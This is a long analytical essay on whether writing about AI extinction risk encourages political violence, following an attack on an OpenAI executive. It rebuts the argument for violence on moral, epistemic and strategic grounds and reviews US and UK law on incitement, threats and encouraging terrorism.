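Krishnan's phrase "logical outcome" could mean that readers will turn to violence or that they would be right to do so. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, was making the first kind of claim when he said that the doomers' ideas "do have consequences" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*). So was Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, which calls the violence "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Either claim could be true without the other,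 since readers might turn to violence through bad reasoning, or might be justified in violence but never act.

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* gives the longest argument for the claim about justification. It claims that most people in the AI safety movement embrace utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by the total good and harm it causes, so a greater danger justifies a more extreme response. It concludes that they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action", and asks what they will do if democracy proves too slow and the companies keep going.

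Other supporters of AI use the same argument as a taunt. thezvi collected posts in which they tell people who fear extinction either to be violent or to admit that they don't mean it. One called them cowards for refusing. A few people who fear AI also seem to accept the argument's conclusion. One reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that we should neither expect nor hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

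### The argument in five premises

The people who make the charge usually mention only the danger and the failure of politics. To reach violence, the argument needs more than that:

1. If companies keep making AI more powerful, it will probably kill everyone.
2. Lawful ways of stopping them are failing.
3. Attacking the people or companies involved would make extinction less likely.
4. When lawful means have failed, it is right to use violence that makes extinction less likely.
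5. Someone who has concluded that all this is true can trust his own judgement enough to kill because of it.

Therefore, he should accept violence.

The fourth premise is very powerful if "less likely" includes tiny changes. There are about 8 billion people alive. If killing one person lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, so a strict utilitarian would have to approve. To reject the attack, she would have to show that it wouldn't help even slightly or that it would do harm, or else stop deciding such questions by multiplying lives by probabilities. The Dossier is right about this, and the same calculation applies if someone puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent.

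Whether lawful means are failing depends partly on how long one is willing to wait. Wright points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. He thinks the impression that rich people are blocking a fair hearing may have driven the attacker as much as anything Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky is less gloomy about politicians than one might expect. He told the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres that an AI could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting chips, and he thinks his words may have contributed to that change.

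Yudkowsky also objects to critics who seem to reason that because the belief could lead to violence, it must be false or nobody should express it. Whether a machine can kill everyone depends on the machine. Similarly, if a doctor finds that a dangerous virus has leaked from a laboratory, that finding isn't false just because a patient's father might attack the laboratory.

### The 2023 article in *Time*

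Critics often say that Yudkowsky has already endorsed violence, citing his March 2023 article in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for governments to close all the large computing clusters used to train the most powerful AI systems, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower that limit over time, with no exceptions for armies. He also wanted countries to track every specialised chip sold and to make immediate agreements to stop the work moving abroad.

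If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to say openly that they would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

That last point caused much of the uproar. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and many people thought he wanted to drop nuclear bombs on data centres. Soon after the article came out, he explained that he meant conventional weapons. He saw a risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing its data centre.

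He had said something worse in an earlier interview on the podcast *Bankless*. Trying to describe a world that had survived, he asked how we could get to the point where the United States and China had a treaty committing both to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. After people found the remark, he said he had spoken off the cuff and was not proposing a policy. "I recant and apologize for that phrasing," he wrote.

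In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky calls the claim that he proposed "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quotation. He never used those words, and he had withdrawn the closest remark he had made. But he doesn't mention that remark in the essay, and a reader brought it up in the comments. His complaint would have been more convincing if he had disclosed the remark and its withdrawal himself.

### Force by states and attacks by individuals

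Yudkowsky says plainly that in calling for a treaty backed by bombers, he is calling for force. He distinguishes force that people can foresee and avoid, because it comes from a short list of authorities whose rules they can learn, from force that may come from anyone at any time. In a country that works well, for example, a woman who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her over them. The tax may still be unjust, but she can plan her life around it.

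By that standard, firebombing an executive's house is nothing like enforcing a treaty. No treaty forbids what OpenAI does, so Altman could not have avoided the attack by obeying one. He also could not have known who had decided to punish him, or what would satisfy the next attacker.

Some readers of the essay objected that states don't always behave this way. One, who lives in Russia, explained that the authorities there write laws so broadly that everybody breaks them, and then choose whom to punish. Another said he thought Parliament's force in the English Civil War was legitimate because it was the king who was violating established norms. These are good objections to equating state force with predictable and avoidable force, but they don't justify a lone attacker's violence, which follows no known rules.

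A strike on a country that never signed the treaty is harder to defend as law enforcement. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in 2023 that this went well beyond enforcing a treaty, since Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries "whether or not they sign up". He has conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that join them and that his proposal is extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. If the allies announced their policy clearly, other governments could foresee a strike and avoid it. The strike could still be illegal, because international law generally forbids attacking another state except in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval. A person can reject the whole proposal on those grounds without mistaking it for advice to private citizens.

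Some people mistake the proposed air strikes for an endorsement of private violence. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, says the doomers "want to start blowing up stuff" and cites the air strikes. An X user whom thezvi quotes went further, arguing that if bombing another country would be moral, Yudkowsky's only reason to oppose smaller acts of violence is that they work less well. Yudkowsky's article makes this mistake easier than a proposal to enforce fishing quotas would, because it ranks preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, and one murder can seem minor compared with a nuclear war.

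Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, raised a related worry in an interview after the attack. He said that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. Most of the misreadings on record come from hostile critics, who had no intention of attacking anyone. Garry's List reports that Moreno-Gama recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book four months before the attack. If so, he knew of a book that calls for action by governments, and he ignored that remedy. His recommendation doesn't show that he had confused state force with his own, or that he had read the *Time* article.

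### Murder is wrong whatever the stakes

The simplest reply to the charge is that some acts remain wrong however much good they might do. thezvi writes that political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", though he makes an exception for states enforcing the law. On this view, a person can believe that everyone will probably die and that a murder would prevent it, and still refuse to commit it.

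Many people who hold firm rules about killing still allow exceptions. Nearly everyone thinks it right to shoot a gunman who is firing into a crowd if nothing else will stop him. Some philosophers, called threshold deontologists, think that even the rule against killing innocent people gives way when the alternative is bad enough. Human extinction would pass almost any threshold. Someone who accepts such exceptions can't dismiss the argument that the stakes justify violence just by saying that murder is wrong.

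She can point out that shooting the gunman ends the danger, that the danger is immediate, and that he is plainly trying to kill people. Killing an AI executive, by contrast, would leave his company and its competitors still developing AI. The catastrophe, if it comes, may be years away, and the executive may sincerely think he is preventing it. So the usual reasons for permitting defensive killing don't apply, though some of them depend on facts that could change.

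The premise also permits killings that those who fear extinction would hate. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to cure those diseases could conclude that campaigners for a pause are causing thousands of deaths a day, and that violence against them is justified. thezvi reports that some supporters of AI already call their opponents murderers for this reason. If people may kill whoever they think stands in the way of humanity's survival, then each side may kill the other.

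### Distrusting the argument for murder

In a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky gave a different reason for keeping to a firm rule. He argued that evolution has left people with a bias they can't see. People who seize power usually believe sincerely that they are doing it for the good of the tribe, but they usually end up serving themselves. If someone finds an excellent argument for breaking the rule against murder, the most likely explanation is that his thinking has gone wrong.

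Yudkowsky applied this to a familiar puzzle in which the only way to save five people is to kill one. He accepted that a being without such biases, which knew the facts, should kill the one. But he refused to give the same answer for himself, because a human can't be as certain as the person in the puzzle is supposed to be. The feeling of certainty comes from the same unreliable mind.

Suppose 100 people each become convinced that killing a certain executive would help to prevent extinction, and only one of them is right. His attack would lower the risk by one percentage point, but each of the 99 mistaken attacks would raise it by a tenth of a point by discrediting the people working for a ban. If all 100 act, the risk rises by nearly 9 points. If they all keep to the rule against violence, it doesn't change. The one who is right can't tell from his confidence that he is, because the other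 99 are just as confident.

But the result changes if the mistaken attacks only kill their victims and have no effect on the risk. One percentage point of 8 billion lives is 80 million, far more than 99. To reject the attacks, a utilitarian therefore needs some reason to think that the mistaken ones make extinction more likely. Someone who thinks murder is wrong whatever its consequences can reject them without this calculation.

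### One attack and a worldwide industry

Most of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is about whether violence would achieve anything. Yudkowsky argues that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, because an AI trained in Iceland could kill people in California, so removing one executive or one laboratory wouldn't be enough. If Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its staff would take jobs elsewhere and Nvidia would sell its AI chips to other buyers.

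He contrasts this with causes in which a small success still helps. People who stop one coal-fired power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air. But if extinction is coming, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity. He compares violence to a parent killing puppies because her child has cancer. However certain she is of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't treat the cancer.

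Another reader thought the comparison misrepresented how an attacker thinks. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence over AI, so an attacker might hope to gain a little time. A different reader argued that time is valuable because a few extra months could allow a treaty or a technical breakthrough. This is a real weakness in Yudkowsky's argument, because he shows that killing one person wouldn't stop AI, while the argument from stakes requires only that it would slightly reduce the risk.

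The reader who valued extra months was defending lawful local campaigns, which also seem pointless by Yudkowsky's reasoning. These campaigns may gain little time by themselves, but they can persuade other places to join. Violence is worse than useless only if it drives potential allies away.

### The trust that a treaty needs

Yudkowsky thinks it would. A ban would require governments that dislike each other to cooperate for decades, and voters to accept it. He compares this with the spread of nuclear weapons after 1945, when many people expected every country to build them and fight a war with them. Those people built a system of treaties and inspections rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported much of that system.

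An attack makes such cooperation harder. It lets opponents of regulation present everyone who wants a ban as dangerous, and it frightens off people who might have joined the campaign. Another campaigner, who phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn them about Kirchner, adds that an attack would give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Governments might also start treating AI as a national security issue, with less public oversight and less interest in working with other countries.

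Yudkowsky cites the taunts as evidence for this. He argues that if people who want AI to advance thought violence would slow it down, they would fear it and would not be daring their opponents to try it. The argument is shrewd, but some of the taunters may only be showing off, and people who post insults on X are not reliable judges of political strategy.

The Dossier asks what happens if the law fails. The answer is bleak, because the failure of lawful means doesn't mean that unlawful ones would work. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die, but he still opposed private violence.

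### Does violence help a cause?

Yudkowsky says that statistics favour non-violent movements but cites none, and several readers asked to see them. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, and members of Stop AI liked to quote their research. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the mainly non-violent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Non-violent campaigns attracted more people and more often persuaded soldiers and officials to change sides.

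The comparison is observational, and groups may take up arms because they face a government that would have crushed any movement. This would lower the success rate of violent campaigns even if violence didn't reduce a movement's chances. It is also difficult to classify whole campaigns as violent or non-violent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots often accompanied supposedly non-violent movements for democracy, and may have helped some of them. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that both methods had become less successful since 2010, with 8 per cent of violent campaigns and fewer than 34 per cent of non-violent ones succeeding.

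These campaigns are also a poor comparison for one man attacking an AI company with a bottle of petrol, because they were mass movements and armed rebellions, mostly against governments. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied a closer comparison. He examined 28 groups on an American government list of terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7 per cent of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did especially badly. His list dates from 2001, so he may have missed groups that won earlier and disbanded.

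Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that counties near non-violent protests shifted towards the Democrats, who by then were the party more favourable to civil rights. To measure the effect of violence, he used rainfall after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain kept people indoors, so rainier places had less rioting for reasons unrelated to their politics. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

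That is the best evidence of a backlash, although rain can affect politics in other ways and riots differ from assassination attempts. Violence also hasn't always caused a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, Black and white voters in the area became more supportive of spending on public schools.

Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which participants read about real or fictional protests and then said how much they supported the cause. Non-violent action raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, which means that about 57 times in 100, someone who had read about it would be more supportive than someone who hadn't. Violent action changed support by −0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12, so it may have slightly reduced support, slightly raised it or had no effect.

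One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed this research and thought it 80 per cent likely that violent protests don't work, but only 40 per cent likely that they backfire. That reading is sensible, though rather confident. Another objected that violence can also succeed by scaring people into silence or concessions, which the experiments don't measure, and that few academics would want to publish a paper recommending violence. A third pointed to the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, which made people talk about health insurance. But getting attention is much easier than getting China and the United States to agree to a treaty, and the attention may go to the murderer rather than the issue.

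No conceivable study could exclude a benefit as small as one in a billion. But the research gives an attacker no reason to expect that benefit rather than an equally small harm. If he can't tell which is more likely, the two cancel out in his calculation, and only the victim's death remains. Wasow's results suggest that harm is more likely in a country where the cause needs voters. Present evidence is enough to reject the third premise, but not enough to be as confident as Yudkowsky is that violence is useless.

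### Whether "it would not work" is too weak

Some people found Yudkowsky's 2026 essay disturbing because so much of it was about whether violence works, and they asked whether he would support terrorism if it did. He said no and referred them to his older essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". But a reader who doesn't know that essay could miss how much of his opposition comes from it.

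thezvi has little patience with the question. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is immoral, he argues, so writers spend their time on the part that isn't obvious. He thinks it absurd to treat a person who gives one reason against violence as if he had denied all the others. He is right about the logic. Someone who says that stealing a car would get you arrested has not said that theft is fine if nobody is looking.

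Yudkowsky also says in the essay that good people might accept a moral argument against violence but others would not, while the argument that violence wouldn't save anyone applies to both. A person who is seriously considering an attack has probably already decided that ordinary morality doesn't cover the end of the world. Showing him that murder would help the companies might dissuade him even if telling him that it is evil does not. Nate Soares makes the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

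The objection still has some force. A person who opposes murder only because it fails has to reconsider whenever somebody proposes a cleverer attack, and would be easier to persuade than someone who refuses to consider murder at all. One reader of the essay also explained that long arguments about effectiveness make people uneasy because most people expect a decent person to say at once that terrorism is wrong. When a writer compares consequences instead, readers can't predict what his reasoning will lead him to conclude, even if he reaches the right conclusion this time.

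### Which premise each reply rejects

| Reply | Premise rejected | Does it hold even if an attack could reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Murder is wrong whatever the stakes | 4, that reducing the risk makes violence right | Yes |
| People who reason their way to murder are usually mistaken | 5, that the attacker can trust his judgement | Yes, because he couldn't know that he was the exception |
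| One attack would not stop a worldwide industry | 3, that an attack makes extinction less likely | No |
| Violence destroys the trust and law that a treaty needs | 3, and it makes the failure described in 2 more likely | No |

A person can accept any of these replies and still expect AI to kill everyone, because none of them rejects the first premise. Krishnan is therefore wrong that violence is the logical outcome of the book's title. At most, AI-risk writing supplies the premise that AI is dangerous and, when the writer despairs of politics, the premise that lawful means are failing. But a reader who already thinks that killing works, that a good enough end permits it and that he can trust his own judgement needs only those two premises to complete the argument for violence. Covarrubias's worry about that reader remains even though the argument is bad.

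## What the law treats as incitement

US courts allow punishment for incitement only under narrow conditions, so a writer can give a violent reader some of his reasons, or even tell him that violence would be right, without committing a crime. The courts are stricter about instructions and threats. British law is harsher on people who express approval of violence.

### Intent, imminence and likelihood

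The American test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm, where some of the hooded Klansmen carried guns. He said in a speech that if the government kept suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction and the law.

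In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker is trying to bring about "imminent lawless action" and the speech is likely to cause it, and a prosecutor has to prove both.

Intent means the speaker wanted the crime to happen. Justice Elena Kagan later explained, in a passage the ABA Journal quotes, that the words must be "intended" to produce disorder, not just likely to, and that this applies in civil suits as well as prosecutions. Someone who foresees that a listener may turn violent, but hopes he won't, has not incited him.

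The crime must also be imminent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing anti-war protesters off a street when one protester said loudly that they would take the street later. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because at most he had urged people to break the law at some indefinite time. A delay gives listeners time to calm down or hear the other side, and the police time to act.

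The likelihood requirement is harder to apply to a book than to a speech. In the invented example, six of a book's 2 million readers attack somebody in a year, so the chance that any particular reader will attack is about 3 in a million. But if the book caused those attacks, the chance that at least one reader would attack somebody that year was over 99 per cent. A prosecutor who called violence "likely" because of that second figure would still lose, because attacks scattered over a year are not imminent and the author may not have wanted them. So what people call stochastic terrorism is usually not incitement under American law.

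The Supreme Court once used a looser test. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders after weighing how serious the threatened harm was, "discounted by its improbability", against the loss of free speech. Under that test, a tiny chance of a terrible crime might justify banning a book. Justice William Douglas agreed with the result in Brandenburg's case and complained that the threats in the older cases had been "often loud but always puny".

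### Heated words followed by violence

In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co*, a case about a speaker whose supporters did turn violent. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants in 1966. Charles Evers, who worked for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, told a crowd in 1969 that if any of them went into the boycotted stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck". During the boycott some people had fired shots at houses and threatened shoppers. The merchants sued Evers and the NAACP, and the Mississippi courts held them liable for the lost business.

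The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. The violence on record had come weeks or months after an earlier speech by Evers, and nobody had shown that any followed his 1969 speech. The justices added that if violence had promptly followed his words, his liability would have been a substantial question. So they did not give speakers complete protection, even for emotional language in a good cause.

The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to hold the NAACP liable, because nobody had found that the organisation authorised the violence or approved it afterwards. By the same reasoning, PauseAI would not be liable for the attack on Altman's home just because Moreno-Gama had posted on its server.

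### The publisher of a murder manual

American courts give less protection to a text that helps somebody commit a crime. In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Silver Spring, Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit the boy's money. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a murder manual from the Colorado publisher Paladin Press, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the killings.

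Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. It conceded this only so that a judge could decide, without a trial, whether the First Amendment protected even a publisher with that purpose. Outside that legal argument, Paladin's owner said the book was for fantasy and entertainment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*.

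The trial judge accepted Paladin's argument and dismissed the case, but in 1997 a federal appeals court reversed him. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, reprint the main part of Judge Michael Luttig's opinion. Luttig reasoned that advocacy tries to change what people think about the law, and that a free country needs even the most extreme advocacy. Teaching someone how to commit a murder, in his view, is a way of taking part in it. An accomplice who explains a method to the killer in person can't escape punishment by saying he only used words, and Luttig saw no reason to excuse a publisher who does the same in print. Because the book wasn't advocacy, the relatives did not have to show that the murders were imminent when Paladin sold it.

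Luttig limited how far his ruling applies to other authors. He accepted that the First Amendment may forbid liability when a publisher merely knows or could foresee that somebody will misuse its information. Otherwise the author of a chemistry textbook could be liable if a reader built a bomb. He also expected lawsuits over "copycat" crimes to almost always fail, because a novelist or film-maker who depicts a murder doesn't intend to help anyone commit one.

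The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 1998, and Paladin settled in May 1999, days before the trial, so no jury decided whether it had aided the murders. Paladin paid the families millions of dollars and stopped selling the book. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Publisher of 'hit man' manual settles lawsuit* (1999), Paladin's insurer decided to settle, and the book's text was already online. Paladin's lawyer feared that courts would apply Luttig's ruling broadly. A Louisiana court did cite the ruling when it let a victim sue the director Oliver Stone over his film *Natural Born Killers*, but a judge dismissed that suit in 2001.

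### Threats

A true threat is a statement that seriously conveys that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The speaker doesn't have to intend to carry out the threat, because the fear it causes is itself a harm.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a speaker must have known to be convicted of making a threat. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, imagining her death in some of them, and had opened new accounts whenever she blocked him. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, whatever he thought of them. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside and required the state to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware of a substantial risk that people would take his words as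 a threat of violence and sent them anyway.

In Counterman v. Colorado, Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that recklessness is enough to punish someone for making threats, and she recognised that it is easier to prove than intent. She kept the stricter intent requirement for incitement because strong political advocacy can come within "a hair's-breadth" of it, while threats have less to do with politics.

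### Platforms and the Buffalo shooting

Victims sometimes sue the companies that showed an attacker what he read. On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white supremacist, murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies. They conceded that the racist posts he had read were protected speech, but claimed that the platforms were defective products, designed to addict him and keep showing him racist and violent content.

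The companies relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a majority of the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, agreed with them, reasoning that choosing which posts to show is what publishers do. The majority added that the First Amendment would protect the recommendations even if they counted as the companies' own speech. It admitted that this was a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position for the companies.

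New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three, but for different reasons. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the majority found the victims had not adequately identified addictive features in the platforms of Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan, and had not shown that the shooting was a reasonably foreseeable result of the designs of Meta, Google, Reddit and Snap. The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* quotes the majority as calling Gendron's actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It also says the ruling preserved the companies' immunity under Section 230, whereas WXXI News says the majority left that question open. WXXI News' account is probably right, because it quotes a group that had supported the companies and also considers the question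 unresolved.

Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings are now common enough to have put the companies on notice. Her disagreement with the majority is much like the one over stochastic terrorism. Nobody could have identified Gendron in advance, but somebody like him may be foreseeable among hundreds of millions of users. In the days after the ruling, a lawyer for one victim's family told the Associated Press that they were assessing their options.

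Section 230 wouldn't help the author of a book or post about AI, because it covers only what other people write. But if these judges considered the design of Gendron's feeds too remote from the massacre, a court applying their reasoning would be unlikely to hold an author liable for a warning that never mentioned violence. The law also leaves platforms free to remove posts.

### Britain's offence of encouraging terrorism

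Section 1 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. This includes indirect encouragement, such as glorifying a past or future attack in a way that invites readers to copy it. The publisher must intend the statement to encourage people or be reckless about whether it will do so. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

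In Britain, prosecutors don't have to show that violence was imminent or likely, or that the statement encouraged anyone. Brandenburg's talk of "revengeance", which an American court couldn't punish, might be a crime there.

The offence depends on a broad definition of terrorism, which covers serious violence or serious damage to property intended to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In 2007 the English Court of Appeal held that this includes violence against a dictatorship, so someone who praises an armed uprising against a dictator could be guilty. The main safeguard is that the Director of Public Prosecutions or an equivalent official must consent to each prosecution, so a good deal depends on that official's judgement.

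| Legal category | What the speaker must have intended or known | Must violence be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement (US) | He intended it | Yes |
| Aiding a crime through instructions (US) | He intended to help, as Paladin conceded | No |
| True threat (US) | He knew people might well take his words as a threat | No |
| Encouraging terrorism (UK) | He intended to encourage it or was reckless about doing so | No |

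### Three texts about AI

A book that predicts human extinction from AI is lawful in both the United States and Britain. Its author doesn't urge anyone to commit a crime, so the book meets no part of the Brandenburg test for incitement, even if she knows that a few readers might turn violent. A statement that AI will kill everyone isn't a true threat either, since the author isn't saying she will do the killing. In Britain, a reasonable person wouldn't understand a call for a treaty as encouragement to terrorism. But an author who praised a past attacker as an example to follow would risk prosecution there.

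A post saying that an AI executive deserves to be harmed is advocacy of violence, and the First Amendment usually protects it. It would probably be incitement if the writer sent it to an angry crowd outside the executive's house. It could also be a threat. In 2009 Hal Turner, an American blogger, wrote that three federal judges "deserve to be killed" and added their photographs and work addresses. A jury convicted him of threatening them, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, although one judge thought he had only advocated violence. In Britain the post could be criminal even without photographs or addresses, if a reasonable person would think it encouraged an attack that met the definition of terrorism.

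A document that names targets and asks readers to kill them, as the one allegedly found on Moreno-Gama did, would be an offence in Britain if the killings would count as terrorism. In the United States, a prosecution for incitement could fail even though the author plainly intends violence, because the violence may not be imminent if he is asking strangers to act at any time. A better charge would be solicitation, which means asking someone to commit a particular crime. The First Amendment does not protect solicitation, and prosecutors do not have to show that the crime was imminent. In 2008 Bill White, an American neo-Nazi, posted a juror's name, address and phone numbers. He did not openly ask anyone to hurt the juror, but a jury convicted him of soliciting violence. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and an appeals court reinstated it in 2012. A request to kill named people would be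 a clearer case of solicitation. Those people could also see the document as a threat, and under Luttig's reasoning, supplying their addresses to help a killer would count as assistance.

### Why lawful speech can still deserve blame

Legal protection does not settle whether a writer is morally responsible for what a reader does. Brandenburg won his case, but that does not mean his speech was decent or harmless.

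American law leaves this gap deliberately. In Counterman's case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that people who fear prosecution avoid lawful statements as well as unlawful ones. They may misjudge where the line is, expect a court to misjudge it, or be unable to afford a lawyer. Judges therefore protect some harmful speech so that people won't be afraid to say true or useful things, and they accept that some dangerous speakers will go free.

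If writers were liable whenever a warning about AI foreseeably contributed to an attack, an AI company could sue its critics after any act of violence, and governments that invest heavily in AI would have a motive to prosecute them. A scientist with good evidence of a danger might keep quiet because she couldn't control how a stranger would respond. If she were right about the danger, the public would lose a warning it needed.

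Moral criticism can silence people too, but it doesn't put them in prison, so critics can reasonably hold writers to a higher standard than the law does. They can fault a writer for carelessness, which isn't enough for incitement under American law. If a reader tells a writer that he is thinking of killing an executive and the writer answers with a joke, the writer has probably committed no crime but has still behaved very badly.

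## What writers, researchers and campaign groups can do

An author who breaks no law can still share the blame for what a reader does. Her share depends on whether her words contributed to the act, whether she could have foreseen it, whether she wanted it, and how careful she was.

### When an author shares the blame

Suppose an engineer writes in a newspaper that the dam above a town may fail, and a reader shoots one of the dam's owners. If he wouldn't have done it without reading her article, she helped cause the shooting, but so did the shop that sold him the newspaper, and nobody would blame the shop.

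Whether a writer could foresee violence matters more. Daniel Pipes could say after the Oslo massacre that he had never imagined views like his leading to violence. Since April 2026, nobody who warns of extinction from AI can say that. But people foresee harm from many things they are right to do. A council that builds a road knows that somebody will eventually die on it. The engineer has to consider that her article might lead a reader to violence, but she may still decide to publish it.

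If she hoped that somebody would shoot the owners, she did something very wrong even if nobody acted on what she wrote. Serious critics rarely accuse AI-risk writers of wanting violence and mostly accuse them of carelessness, which is harder to judge.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. He reasoned that people should take a precaution if

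B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the dam will fail and kill 2,000 people, and a one in three chance that her article will get it mended in time. Publishing then saves about 67 lives on average (0.1 × 1/3 × 2,000). If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the article leads a reader to kill an owner, publishing causes 0.001 deaths on average. Silence would prevent those deaths, but its burden would be about 67 lives. Silence would be worse even if she has exaggerated the danger from the dam a thousandfold.

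Now suppose she also calls the owners murderers, which doubles the chance of a killing and does nothing to get the dam mended. Leaving the word out would save 0.001 lives, so she should leave it out. The value of the warning doesn't excuse the word, because she could have given the warning without it. If the insult helped, perhaps by bringing angry voters to a council meeting, she would have to weigh that too.

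Writers on extinction risk need to make this comparison sentence by sentence even more than the engineer does. Because 8 billion lives are at stake, a book that made extinction even slightly less likely would do enough good to outweigh several murders, and its author could use that to excuse any careless line.

People on both sides tend to argue about the whole message rather than how it is expressed. Shoshana Weissmann wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and had to stop. Her demand covers cautious scientific papers as well as tirades. The campaigner who phoned AI companies about Kirchner argues in *You can't trust violence* that blaming people who raise awareness of the risk is a "ridiculous double standard", because the risk is "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A reader replied that followers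 of dangerous ideologies also consider their core beliefs facts, and that the attack should be a warning to the campaigner. The reader is right that even a true belief can be expressed in unsafe ways.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wants more restraint, told Fortune that nobody should be surprised when someone takes extreme action after prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks this can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. It could, but studies of readers so far don't show how often this happens. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos doesn't blame the AI safety community, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". His position is more useful because people can accept a duty to help prevent attacks even if they aren't to blame for earlier ones.

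### Less apocalyptic language

Jordyn Abrams, a counter-terrorism researcher at George Washington University, wants people, especially the executives who build AI, to talk about it in less apocalyptic terms. She argues that people who expect the end of the world may feel free of ordinary ethical rules. She compares them with the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality, and with white supremacists who attack power grids and other infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society. She still wants companies to be open about the dangers, but concludes that what people say about AI "must be based on facts and not fear".

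These comparisons are weak evidence about AI-risk writing. The Islamic State also ordered its followers to kill and celebrated when they did, so its violence can't show what apocalyptic belief does without such orders. For her AI example, Abrams writes that Ziz LaSota came to embrace violence as a way to stop AI, but none of the killings linked to the Zizians is known to have been about AI.

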